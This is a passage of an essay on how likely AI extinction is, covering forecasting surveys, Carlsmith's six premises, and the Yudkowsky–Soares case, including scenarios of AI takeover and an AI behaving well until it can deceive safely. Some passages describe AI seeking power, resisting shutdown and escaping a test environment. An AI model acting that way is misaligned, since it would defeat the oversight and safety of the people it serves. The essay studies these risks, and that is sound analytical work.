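The drop has two plausible explanations. People may associate percentages with ordinary uncertainty, such as elections, and odds with lotteries. The examples may also have pulled answers down, since several described very rare events. The researchers changed both at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects. One commenter on the tournament's announcement wanted the test repeated with more common events, such as two people in a room of ten sharing a birthday.

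Katja Grace replies in the AI Impacts FAQ that people who mean one in a million would write 0 or 1 rather than 5. She adds that the effect is extreme and that she knew of only one study that had found it. Even if other studies confirmed it, she says, someone would still have to show that the tiny numbers are more reliable. She also argues that people who think about AI risk for a long time would come across other rare events, and would then lower their estimates if they really believed the low numbers. In her survey, those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher estimates.

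Her last argument is weaker than the others. People who read a lot about AI risk will see many arguments about AI and perhaps very few statistics about lightning, and worried people are more likely to do that reading. The experiment does show that a median of 2% or 5% means very little when it comes from people who have hardly considered the question. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of how machine-learning researchers would answer in the "1 in X" format. One of the institute's employees, who had not expected such a large effect, guessed that it would be smaller among experts with settled views and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A commenter replied that even a thousandfold drop would transform the debate.

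But Grace's defence works very well for high probabilities, which are the answers that matter for finding people who expect to die. Somebody who thinks AI will probably kill everyone would not write "1 in 30 million" because of an example about lightning, especially after seeing a coin toss on the same list as an example of an even chance. If anything, the "1 in X" format makes it hard for such people to answer accurately, because no whole number X expresses a probability between 50% and 100%.

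### The forecasters' record

Superforecasters earned that title by accurately forecasting questions, mostly about politics and economics, that resolve within about two years. The tournament can be used to check how well they forecast AI. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* shows that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate overall on these questions.

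Superforecasters did much worse on AI. In 2022 they gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)*. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One such miss proves little, but the superforecasters gave an average of only 9.7% to the AI outcomes that came about, compared with 24.6% among the domain experts. Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters, who were more sceptical, were further off. These figures all come from Longterm Wiki, whose summaries are machine-written, so they deserve some caution.

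People closer to the AI safety community have made better forecasts over a shorter period. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed 421 people's predictions for the end of 2025, collected in a survey by the website AI Digest. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

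| What they predicted | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
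| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts for the first two benchmarks were almost exactly right, even though scores rose a lot. Real-world effects were harder to predict. The revenue forecast was only a little over half the actual figure, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk that its models could help create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats from "medium" to "high", which the median respondent had given only a 30% chance. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

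The most useful finding for the extinction debate is that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's AI developments about as accurately as people who expected such machines later. People can agree on how AI systems will score on tests next year and still disagree by decades about when human-level machines will arrive.

A forecast of extinction depends on how soon the forecaster expects powerful AI to arrive, whether its goals will go wrong, whether it could kill everyone, and how well people would respond. Benchmarks test only the first. The superforecasters' poor record on AI is therefore good reason to think their dates for powerful AI were too late, and some reason to think their extinction estimates were too low.

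How much too low their forecasts were depends on what they would have said if they had expected faster progress. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Correcting only the superforecasters' dates would therefore bring their median to around 1%, still far below the worried group's 20% in the 2023 project. They might have given a higher figure if asked to assume AGI several decades before 2070, since that would leave less time to prepare, but the organisers did not ask about that.

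There is also some evidence that superforecasters are not the best available judges. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that the group Samotsvety and the website Metaculus, two of the strongest performers in Scott Alexander's forecasting contests, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that they might have noticed the pattern because they were worried themselves.

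Waiting to see who is right will not help much with moderate estimates either. Suppose that you trust two forecasters equally, and one gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years while the other gives 0.02%. If everyone is alive ten years later, the evidence favours the second forecaster by a factor of only

0.9998 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.1.

If the first forecaster had said 90%, the factor would be about 10. Another decade of life would count seriously against the forecast of people who are nearly certain that AI will kill them within years, but not against a forecast of 10%.

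### Panels in 2025 and 2026

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks a group of experts new questions about AI over several years. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”*, objected to a question behind the panel's first results. It offered slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, but even the slow scenario included AI that could do half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs. Connacher Murphy, one of the researchers, replied that respondents only had to choose the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

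Bouchard also objected to how the institute described the forecasts. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute presented their average of 23% for rapid progress as the probability of rapid progress. The predicted share can be far from the probability. For example, someone who is 51% sure that a volcano will erupt by 2050 should predict that nearly all volcanologists will then say it has erupted. The institute accepted the objection and corrected its wording in December 2025.

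The results of another panel, published in June 2026, seem much more alarming than the tournament's. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, see everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Assuming organisations carry on as they are, the experts put the chance of a *catastrophic* outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the mean estimate was 21.5%.

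"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy, so an outcome could count without killing anyone. Five risks stayed above 10% even with sensible countermeasures. One of these was environmental harm, and another was inequality and unemployment. For misaligned AI, the mean estimate was about 17% without new measures and 9% with them.

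In the 2022 tournament, an event counted as a catastrophe only if it killed more than a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. The AI experts gave this a 0.35% chance by 2030. The definition could explain most of the difference between that estimate and the Delphi figures, although the Delphi experts also answered three years later, after a lot of progress in AI. Saeri and colleagues also report means rather than medians, and their experts rated only the risks they knew well, which they may have learned about because those risks worried them most. The 18 probabilities can't simply be added together, because one disaster could fall into several categories.

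Even a high chance of a catastrophe on this scale implies very little about a person's own death. A disaster that kills one million of eight billion people kills 1 in 8,000. If its chance is 21.5%, and it strikes at random, each person's risk of dying in it is

0.215 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 0.000027, or about 1 in 37,000.

The true risk would be higher if the experts were thinking of much larger death tolls, and lower if they were mostly thinking of money.

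## The arguments for near-certain doom and the case against them

The participants in the forecasting projects argued for weeks or months without converging, even though both sides expected very capable AI by 2100. The people who know the arguments best are just as divided. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superhuman AI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith took most of the same dangers seriously but put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. They mostly agreed on the facts at the time but disagreed sharply on a handful of questions about machines nobody had built.

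### The case for near-certain doom

Yudkowsky published the best-known version of his argument in 2022 as *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Longterm Wiki summarises it as the claim that catastrophe is nearly certain without major breakthroughs in alignment theory, whatever the developers intend. His 2025 book with Soares makes the case for a general audience.

The argument starts with training, in which developers reward behaviour, and many different goals can lead to the same rewarded behaviour. The usual example is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but people want food, sex and company, and they invented contraception. In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI that was trained to make cake but ends up with a goal about how sugar and fat molecules should be arranged. Cake satisfies that goal 94%, but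 a strange crystal that no human would care about satisfies it 99.9%. Nobody can tell that the AI has the wrong goal as long as it makes only cakes.

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, doubts that a very capable AI would have no goals. He argues that to design a machine that works in the real world, a system has to concentrate on the few questions that decide whether the machine will work, and he counts that as planning in pursuit of an objective.

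Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that very few of the goals an AI could end up with are best served by keeping eight billion humans alive and free. In their view, people use land and energy that the AI could put to other uses, and might switch it off or build a competitor. This step has less evidence than the claim about training. Christiano accepts much of the rest of the argument but does not accept this step. He thinks that AI systems might care about humans a little.

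The next claim is that people would lose the fight. UnHerd's *What the tech giants aren't telling us* (2025) explains the book's reasoning with chimpanzees. One chimpanzee can beat a man to death, yet humans have nearly driven the species extinct without meaning to. Carlsmith calls this kind of comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build.

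Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, also supports this claim with arguments beyond the analogy. Its *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) argues that AI has many possible advantages over people, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of these might be enough for AI to outperform people quickly. Software can also run on more hardware, while the skull limits the size of a brain. Bensinger and colleagues cite the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.

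Killing everyone is much harder than winning at Go. Soares describes an AI designing tiny machines that spread undetected into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at the same moment. He thinks the main obstacle is the design, since an AI could earn money anonymously and hire people over the internet to do the laboratory work. Some scientists consider such machines physically impossible. Alexander points out that an AI without them would have trouble using nuclear weapons or an engineered virus against humanity, because it would need people to keep the power stations running until robots could take over.

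The last part of the argument concerns trial and error, the usual way people make technology safe. When early rockets explode on the launch pad, engineers build better ones. Yudkowsky argues that this method fails for the first AI able to kill everyone, because if its goals are wrong, nobody will be left to correct them. Tests on weaker systems can't fully settle whether its goals are right, because none of those systems could have overpowered humanity.

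The conclusion depends on somebody building superintelligence with methods similar to today's, and Bensinger and colleagues say a sufficiently aggressive policy response can prevent the catastrophe. Soares told Carlsmith he would give humanity much better odds if AGI arrived after 2070.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy to state the argument precisely enough for people to say which parts they rejected. It concerns what he calls *APS systems*, which are advanced (they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and are strategically aware (they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people).

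Each probability in the table is conditional on all the premises above it being true. The last column shows what Soares described as his off-the-cuff figures for the same premises.

| Premise (all by 2070) | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Soares |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 100% |
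| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power against people's wishes than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 90% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 95% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 100% |

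Multiplying Carlsmith's figures gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5%.

The same calculation with Soares's figures gives about 69%. Soares and Carlsmith differ most over whether safe systems are much harder to build and whether a trillion-dollar disaster would grow into a total loss of control. These two differences alone would make Soares's result more than five times as high as Carlsmith's. Their differences over timing and incentives raise it by a factor of only about 1.6.

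Carlsmith explains why he stopped well short of certainty on both points. Developers might find it fairly easy to train away the tendency to seek power, tests would probably reveal many problems, and companies would face lawsuits and public anger if they released something dangerous. A disaster that did a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, would still have to grow far larger before humans lost control.

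By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The premises about timing and incentives look much more likely to be true now than in 2021, since companies already sell AI agents that plan and act. But setting both to 100% and leaving the others unchanged would only raise his original 5% estimate to about 10%. Faster progress would also leave less time to prepare, which might raise the other figures. Even so, someone who becomes sure that powerful AI is coming soon still needs further reasons to reach an estimate of 90%.

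None of the six premises requires anyone to die. Carlsmith feared that he and many others would *live to see* humanity lose power permanently. He was also unsure of his numbers. His low and high estimates for each premise gave results from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He warned that the people he talked to most about AI were heavily selected for being worried about it.

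### Does multiplying the steps make the answer too low?

Soares thought the method had produced much of the 5%. A person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%. Six such steps multiply to about 1.6%, and three to 12.5%, whatever the subject. Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

Small differences in how likely each step seems make a big difference when the probabilities are multiplied. Three people who consider the same six steps can reach very different overall estimates if one thinks each step will probably happen, another is more confident, and the third thinks each is very likely.

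| Probability of each step | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4.7% |
| 75% | 18% |
| 90% | 53% |

The people in the top and bottom rows both think every step is more likely than not, yet one holds the small-chance claim and the other expects a catastrophe.

Multiplying is correct as long as each probability takes the earlier steps into account, but people find that hard to do. Suppose that we may live in either of two equally likely worlds. In the bad one, each of four steps towards disaster has a 95% chance, and in the good one each has a 20% chance. Before anything happens, each step looks 57.5% likely, and multiplying that figure by itself four times gives about 11%. The right answer is

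(0.95⁴ + 0.20⁴) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.41, or 41%.

If the first step happens, that is evidence that we are in the bad world, which makes the next step 82% likely. Soares thinks AI is similar, and that a world that has already gone wrong in one or two predicted ways will probably go wrong in the others. Carlsmith agreed that general incompetence could make several premises correlated, but saw little reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AGI arrives.

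Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, made a simpler objection in the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Giving catastrophe a 5% chance means being 95% confident that it won't happen, which seemed to him far too confident about an unprecedented technology. Another commenter defended Carlsmith's method, arguing that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. The commenter added that listing many possible routes to disaster can also mislead, by making disaster seem almost inevitable.

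Carlsmith replied to Soares that some predictions really do require several things to happen, and that anyone making one should have to multiply the probabilities. An example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you. He thought even the simplest argument for doom has at least two parts, since somebody must build the AI and everyone must then die as a result.

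This reply weakens the case for near-certainty, because reaching 90% through six steps requires an average of more than 98% on each. Soares's own figures gave 69% for the six premises and 77% for a version with three. He believed the true figure was higher, partly because a catastrophe could happen in ways the premises leave out, and partly because he suspected he had committed the same fallacy.

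He also argued that Carlsmith should have treated survival, rather than catastrophe, as the outcome that requires several things to be true at once. Survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a careful research culture. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at only 22.5%, though Soares stressed that the numbers were an illustration. The example shows that a person can get a low probability for either outcome by listing enough conditions for it.

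The method can't be the main reason for the disagreement, because Soares used the same six premises as Carlsmith and got a result more than 13 times as high. Carlsmith had predicted something like this in the forum discussion, where he doubted that many of his critics would accept his figures for the premises and reject only the multiplication.

### Sudden or gradual progress

Much of the difference comes from how people imagine the years just before superintelligence. In 2023 Alexander expected many intermediate generations of AI, some at least as clever as the greatest human scientists and still willing to do useful work. Millions of copies might help to solve alignment or prepare defences. If one system warned that somebody could turn a certain virus into a weapon, others could develop vaccines before a hostile AI could use it. For him, the question was whether an AI able to kill everyone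 under hostile conditions would arrive before friendlier systems that could prevent it with human help, and he thought the friendlier systems would come first.

Soares expects AI's abilities to jump. He could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that he couldn't do with a million hours of work by six-year-olds, and he thinks AI might cross a similar gap very quickly. Carlsmith found this example fairly convincing but offered aeroplanes as a counterexample. The first ones flew only hundreds of feet in 1903, and it took time to reach the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic.

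Since then AI has improved through a rapid succession of models rather than in one leap, which fits Alexander's picture better. But gradual progress can still be very fast. Christiano has long expected a more continuous path than Yudkowsky does, and by late 2026 he was warning about what might happen within a year. Alexander had imagined about a decade between AI as capable as a human genius and AI able to kill everyone. If only months separate the two, the friendlier systems will have little time to help.

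### Whether people can learn from early failures

Christiano objected in 2022 that Yudkowsky had conflated two claims. Developers may have to succeed on the first attempt that could kill everyone, but they could still learn from earlier, less dangerous failures. Carlsmith likewise expected researchers to spend years working with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem. He thought it misleading to picture someone pressing a big red button with no idea what will happen.

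Soares doubted both that useful warnings would come and that people would act on them. He thought an AI able to do a trillion dollars' worth of damage would usually be nearly able to kill everyone, so few disasters would fall between the two. He also expected governments to keep allowing risky virus research even after the coronavirus, a $10 trillion warning about pandemics. Carlsmith found the coronavirus example fairly compelling but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that changed attitudes to nuclear power. If a rogue AI killed 50 million people, he could easily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's data centres. Soares granted that this might be enough, but he didn't expect a disaster to fall within such a narrow range.

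The incidents of 2026 have made the question less hypothetical. In August, Robins (2026) explained why his estimate of the probability of doom had risen from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year (*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*). He counted one development against doom. AI companies and officials were trying to change how developers work, which he thought disproved the idea that warnings would either never come or go unheeded. He still thought developers would most likely fail to catch a rogue superintelligence in time. The incidents show that AI systems can fail in public and alarm people long before they can kill everyone, but they don't refute Soares, who was writing about far larger disasters.

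### Whether present models count as evidence

Alexander drew some comfort from the models of 2023, which usually gave helpful answers and did not seem to pursue any single goal. He expected AI to become more single-minded only gradually. He thought we would die if AI became single-minded at an IQ of about 150, but expected us to muddle through if that happened closer to 1,000.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope went further in a long reply to Yudkowsky in March 2023, attacking the comparison with evolution. Evolution shaped people's genes, but people learn most of their values during their lives. Developers adjust an AI's network directly, based on what it does, so Pope thought human learning was a better comparison than evolution, and a more encouraging one. Carlsmith had made a related point to Soares, that evolution wasn't an attempt to give people a particular goal, so it is weak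 evidence about how hard the task is for engineers who are trying.

Pessimists answer that they would expect a dangerous system to behave well too. Alexander compares such a system to a Soviet agent in the American government, who would spend years acting like a perfect patriot. An AI that understood its situation might behave well until it could safely stop. If so, AI systems that people relied on for help with alignment might give them convincing but wrong answers.

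Good behaviour is evidence of good goals only if a system with bad goals would probably behave worse. It is therefore real evidence when a model is too weak to keep up a deception, but it becomes less informative as models get better at recognising tests. It is also weak evidence of how a later model with different training will behave. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 don't fit either side's picture very well, because they were less harmless than optimists had hoped but not patient enough to avoid discovery.

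### Would AI seek power at all?

Yann LeCun rejects the argument at a much earlier step, by denying that AI would have any drive to preserve itself unless somebody built one in. The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes a similar view in *What Does AI Want?*, and his answer to the title question is "nothing much".

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable planner to resist being switched off because that would make its goals harder to reach, not because it inherited an animal instinct. Similarly, a program that learns chess only from the rules and its own results will protect its queen, although nobody told it that queens matter, because losing the queen makes it harder to win. LeCun's objection succeeds only if future systems lack lasting goals or have goals that make them accept being switched off. Developers may achieve this, but it doesn't follow from the fact that machines did not evolve.

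Not everyone accepts that nearly any goal leads to seeking power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to mathematical results used to support that claim, including a 2015 model that Soares helped develop. If Thorstad is right, the theorems don't establish that AI would try to disempower humanity. That would weaken the case for near-certain doom more than it would weaken Carlsmith's argument, since Carlsmith gave only a 40% chance that AI without this problem would be much harder to build than AI with it.

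*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) extracts LeCun's other reasons for optimism from a podcast interview. He expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. He also expects that everyone will have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a spam filter blocks junk email, and that each new method of attack will lead to new defences. Roman Yampolskiy, on the same podcast, compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that it would require extremely complex software that never has a bug, and that a mistake would leave no second chance.

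Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether friendly AI systems could repair the damage after a failure. LeCun's appeal to history is weakest on the second point, because every past disaster that led people to develop defences left survivors.

### The dispute in late 2026

Koçak and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison across 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, released between 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to break guests' arguments into premises and find where opposing arguments conflicted. They identified 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk. The table compares how often each kind of premise appeared with how often it caused a root disagreement, meaning one that would remain even if the two speakers settled all the others.

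| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts. Pessimists most often argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument was that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, but this has become less convincing since many of these interviews took place. A smaller group agreed with LeCun that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it.

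Podcast guests are not a sample of safety researchers, and their public arguments may not be their real reasons. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but they did not check how the models classified the disagreements. The results do agree with those of the 2023 adversarial collaboration, whose participants also differed more over how the world works than over what they valued.

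Koçak and colleagues worry that such disputes could harden into conflicts of identity. An exchange that autumn between Alexander and the psychologist Steven Pinker lends that worry some support. Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate, and Pinker declined because he considers live debates confrontational and a poor way to find the truth. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed with him about debates but called his public writing on AI dishonourable. Pinker replied in November with a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which distinguishes AI safety from AI doom.

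Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and 1998 Fields medalist, is a better guide for somebody who hasn't chosen a side. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes the debate as having layers. The bottom layer holds people's immediate objections, the next holds the standard replies, and above those are replies to the replies. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which his main objection was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. Nobody released the recording, and Gowers suspects this was partly because he had offered little beyond the bottom layer.

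In the autumn of 2026 Gowers read the book by Yudkowsky and Soares within 24 hours and found it better than he had expected. He did not adopt their certainty, and wrote that he was far too unsure to persuade anyone of a particular position. He hoped only that readers who dismiss the risk for bottom-layer reasons would learn that those reasons have answers. He had already joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Its founder, Jacob Tsimerman, had left mathematical research after winning a Fields Medal that summer. The case for the institute doesn't depend on near-certain doom. Gowers noted that if mathematicians lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million.

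He admitted that he had long avoided the subject because he was afraid of where it might lead. He said that in some circles it is not extreme to believe AI has a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk.

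## How people who expect to die from AI explain it and act on it

Some people do hold the belief that Gowers only imagined, and a few have described how they came to it and what they have done about it. Whether people pay into a pension is an unreliable guide to whether they expect to die soon, because some stop saving for other reasons and many who fear the worst keep saving. Sceptics still often trust conduct more than words, arguing that anyone who really expected to die soon would stop paying in.

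### A memoir from London

One candid account is a memoir about AI and pensions that a member of London's effective altruism community wrote for the movement's online forum. The writer warns that the stories rely on a "so so" memory.

At a dinner in spring 2021, a doctoral student in machine learning told the author that people in his lab thought the danger was science fiction, which made him feel lonely and a bit crazy. "I think this thing is actually going to kill me!" he said. The author suspected that the student's misery had more to do with the pandemic lockdowns than with AI. A year later the student had quit his doctorate and felt much better, but he still thought AI would probably kill him.

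In summer 2022, an alignment researcher at a party cheerfully described a plan to use a small AI that people fully understood to check a much larger one. He also said that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. Reports of a whole workplace acting on such a belief are rare, but this one is weak evidence, because he was speaking for colleagues who may have had other reasons, and many British employees who have never thought about AI also pay the minimum.

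In June 2023 about 70 people attended an event on AI governance that the author hosted in East London. As they came in, they stuck notes on a wall chart to show when they expected AGI and how likely they thought it was to cause a catastrophe. Most notes clustered around AGI in about 20 years, with a 25% chance of catastrophe. The second-largest cluster, from "several people", was around AGI in about seven years, with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

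People in the main cluster did not expect AI to kill them. Those in the second cluster may well have done, if by "catastrophe" they meant everyone dying, as the author assumed. Someone at 75% would think their own death within ten years more likely than not if they put the chance of AGI by then above

0.5 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

That is quite plausible for someone whose best guess is seven years. But the author does not say how many of the guests worked on AI safety, and guests could see others' notes before adding their own.

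### Two remarks about retirement

In the summer of 2025, Nate Soares and Dan Hendrycks, two of the field's best-known pessimists, talked to The Atlantic about retirement. Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, reported that Soares did not put money into his 401(k), an American workplace retirement account. "I just don't expect the world to be around," Soares said. Hendrycks gave what sounded like a similar reason. By the time he could draw on any retirement savings, he expected a world in which "everything is fully automated", and added, "if we're around".

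Hendrycks was predicting automation, and mentioned extinction as something that might prevent it. In *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, Tangermann wrote that Hendrycks expected humanity to be gone by the time he retired, and at least one other website repeated the claim. Hendrycks may believe that, since he put his p(doom) above 80% in 2023, but he didn't say it to Wong.

Soares has since been much more specific. In October 2026 Nicholas Thompson, The Atlantic's chief executive, asked him on a podcast whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would not be around in ten years. Soares said it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade", according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). That is very nearly a statement that he expects to die within years, and hardly anyone else in the field has said it so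 plainly. He also said that he did not think it was inevitable and was doing everything he could to stop it. The headline of *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026) nonetheless describes him as "so sure we're all going to die".

His retirement account is weaker evidence than his answer. He told Thompson that he does not save for retirement at all, which was a choice, because leaving Google in 2014 only stopped him from paying into its 401(k). But he said he had not contributed for a decade, and retirement was still decades away when he stopped. To give up saving then, he only needed to expect a catastrophe at some point before he grew old.

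### What the expectation rests on

For some people, the main reason is how soon they expect powerful AI. After Google released the language model Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI showed its video generator Sora, one reader of the London memoir, apparently writing from Australia, regretted every contribution they had made to their pension. Their median estimate of when AGI would arrive had hardly changed, but they now thought it much less likely to take a very long time. The chance of a long wait matters most for a pension, because someone who retires in 2060 needs the world to stay roughly normal until then.

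Others are mainly sure that things will go wrong whenever AGI arrives, a belief that doesn't by itself imply when anyone will die. Soares told Thompson it was like playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of losing but not of which piece would deliver checkmate.

Pessimism about AI often comes partly from doubts about how people will handle it. In the Atlantic article, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that AI companies "still have no plan" for avoiding a loss of control that he thought could be two years away. Soares's estimate of humanity's chances has changed with his view of other people. In 2014 a newspaper reported that he saw only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His colleague Rob Bensinger later wrote that a conference in Puerto Rico had raised Soares's estimate of humanity's chances to at least 10%,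 because people there impressed him with their understanding of the problem and their cooperation. He lowered it again when the political situation got worse and he decided that some of those people understood less than he had thought.

The influence of friends and colleagues is harder to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, warned in 2023 that people might be copying their beliefs from one another. He thought that in an earlier wave of alarm he had seen, people had reached conclusions that made little physical sense mainly because those around them believed the same thing. Bensinger's survey showed that pessimists tend to work together, but people who already agree also seek one another out. Opinions varied even at MIRI, where the five staff members who answered the survey in 2021 put the chance of a drastic loss from unintended AI behaviour at 66%, 70%, 70%,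 96% and 98%. The doctoral student in London had become convinced in a lab where nobody agreed with him.

Anxiety can make a moderate probability feel like a certainty. In February 2023 the memoir's author woke most mornings with a sense of doom and pictured swarms of killer drones over the rooftops. The author suspected several causes, including OpenAI's rapid progress, reading too many posts about doom, the dark winter and not having secured funding for work. The author regularly felt hopeless but, when asked for a probability a month later, said "maybe like 20%?", which is the small-chance claim.

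### "Death with Dignity"

The best-known description of living with near-certain doom is a post that Yudkowsky published on LessWrong on 1 April 2022. It announced that MIRI had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". Yudkowsky wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. He answers "Why, of course!" when an imaginary reader asks at the end whether the post is an April Fool's joke.

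Many readers couldn't tell how much of it he meant. Bensinger explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its staff to share Yudkowsky's pessimism. But Yudkowsky did think humanity's chances were very poor, and looking at it this way helped him keep working.

He measured dignity by humanity's *log odds* of survival, where the odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction. Each doubling of the odds earns one unit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds, from 1/999 to 1/499, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, which takes the odds from 1 to about 2. On this scale both are equally worth doing, although the second saves far more lives on average. Someone who thinks the situation is almost hopeless can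 therefore still feel that their work counts.

Yudkowsky also rejected the desperate behaviour that people might expect from someone with his beliefs. He told readers not to panic in public, lie to gain influence or pretend that an unworkable plan would succeed. He had worked hardest, to the point of burning out, when he thought humanity's chances were nearer 50%. Now that he thought they were much worse, he was taking some time off and "trying a little less hard", so anyone judging his beliefs by his effort would have thought he was becoming less worried.

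The post doesn't say when the catastrophe will happen, so it's better evidence that Yudkowsky thought doom was nearly certain than that he expected to die within years. One reader said it had finally convinced them to work on alignment, and another said it had brought them to tears. The most prominent reply rejected dying with dignity, whatever the odds, because it felt like giving up. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, also found Yudkowsky's framing demotivating. In card games, an out is a card that could still win you the game, so playing to your outs means acting as if that card will turn up. Someone who does this may look hopeful even if they expect to lose.

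### Mowshowitz's advice to the worried

A year later, so many people were asking Mowshowitz how to live with the prospect of doom that he wrote a long list of questions and answers. He thought AI would very probably wipe out everything of value if people built AGI reasonably soon, though he was less sure than Yudkowsky. His main advice was that a normal life is worth living even if the chance of doom is high.

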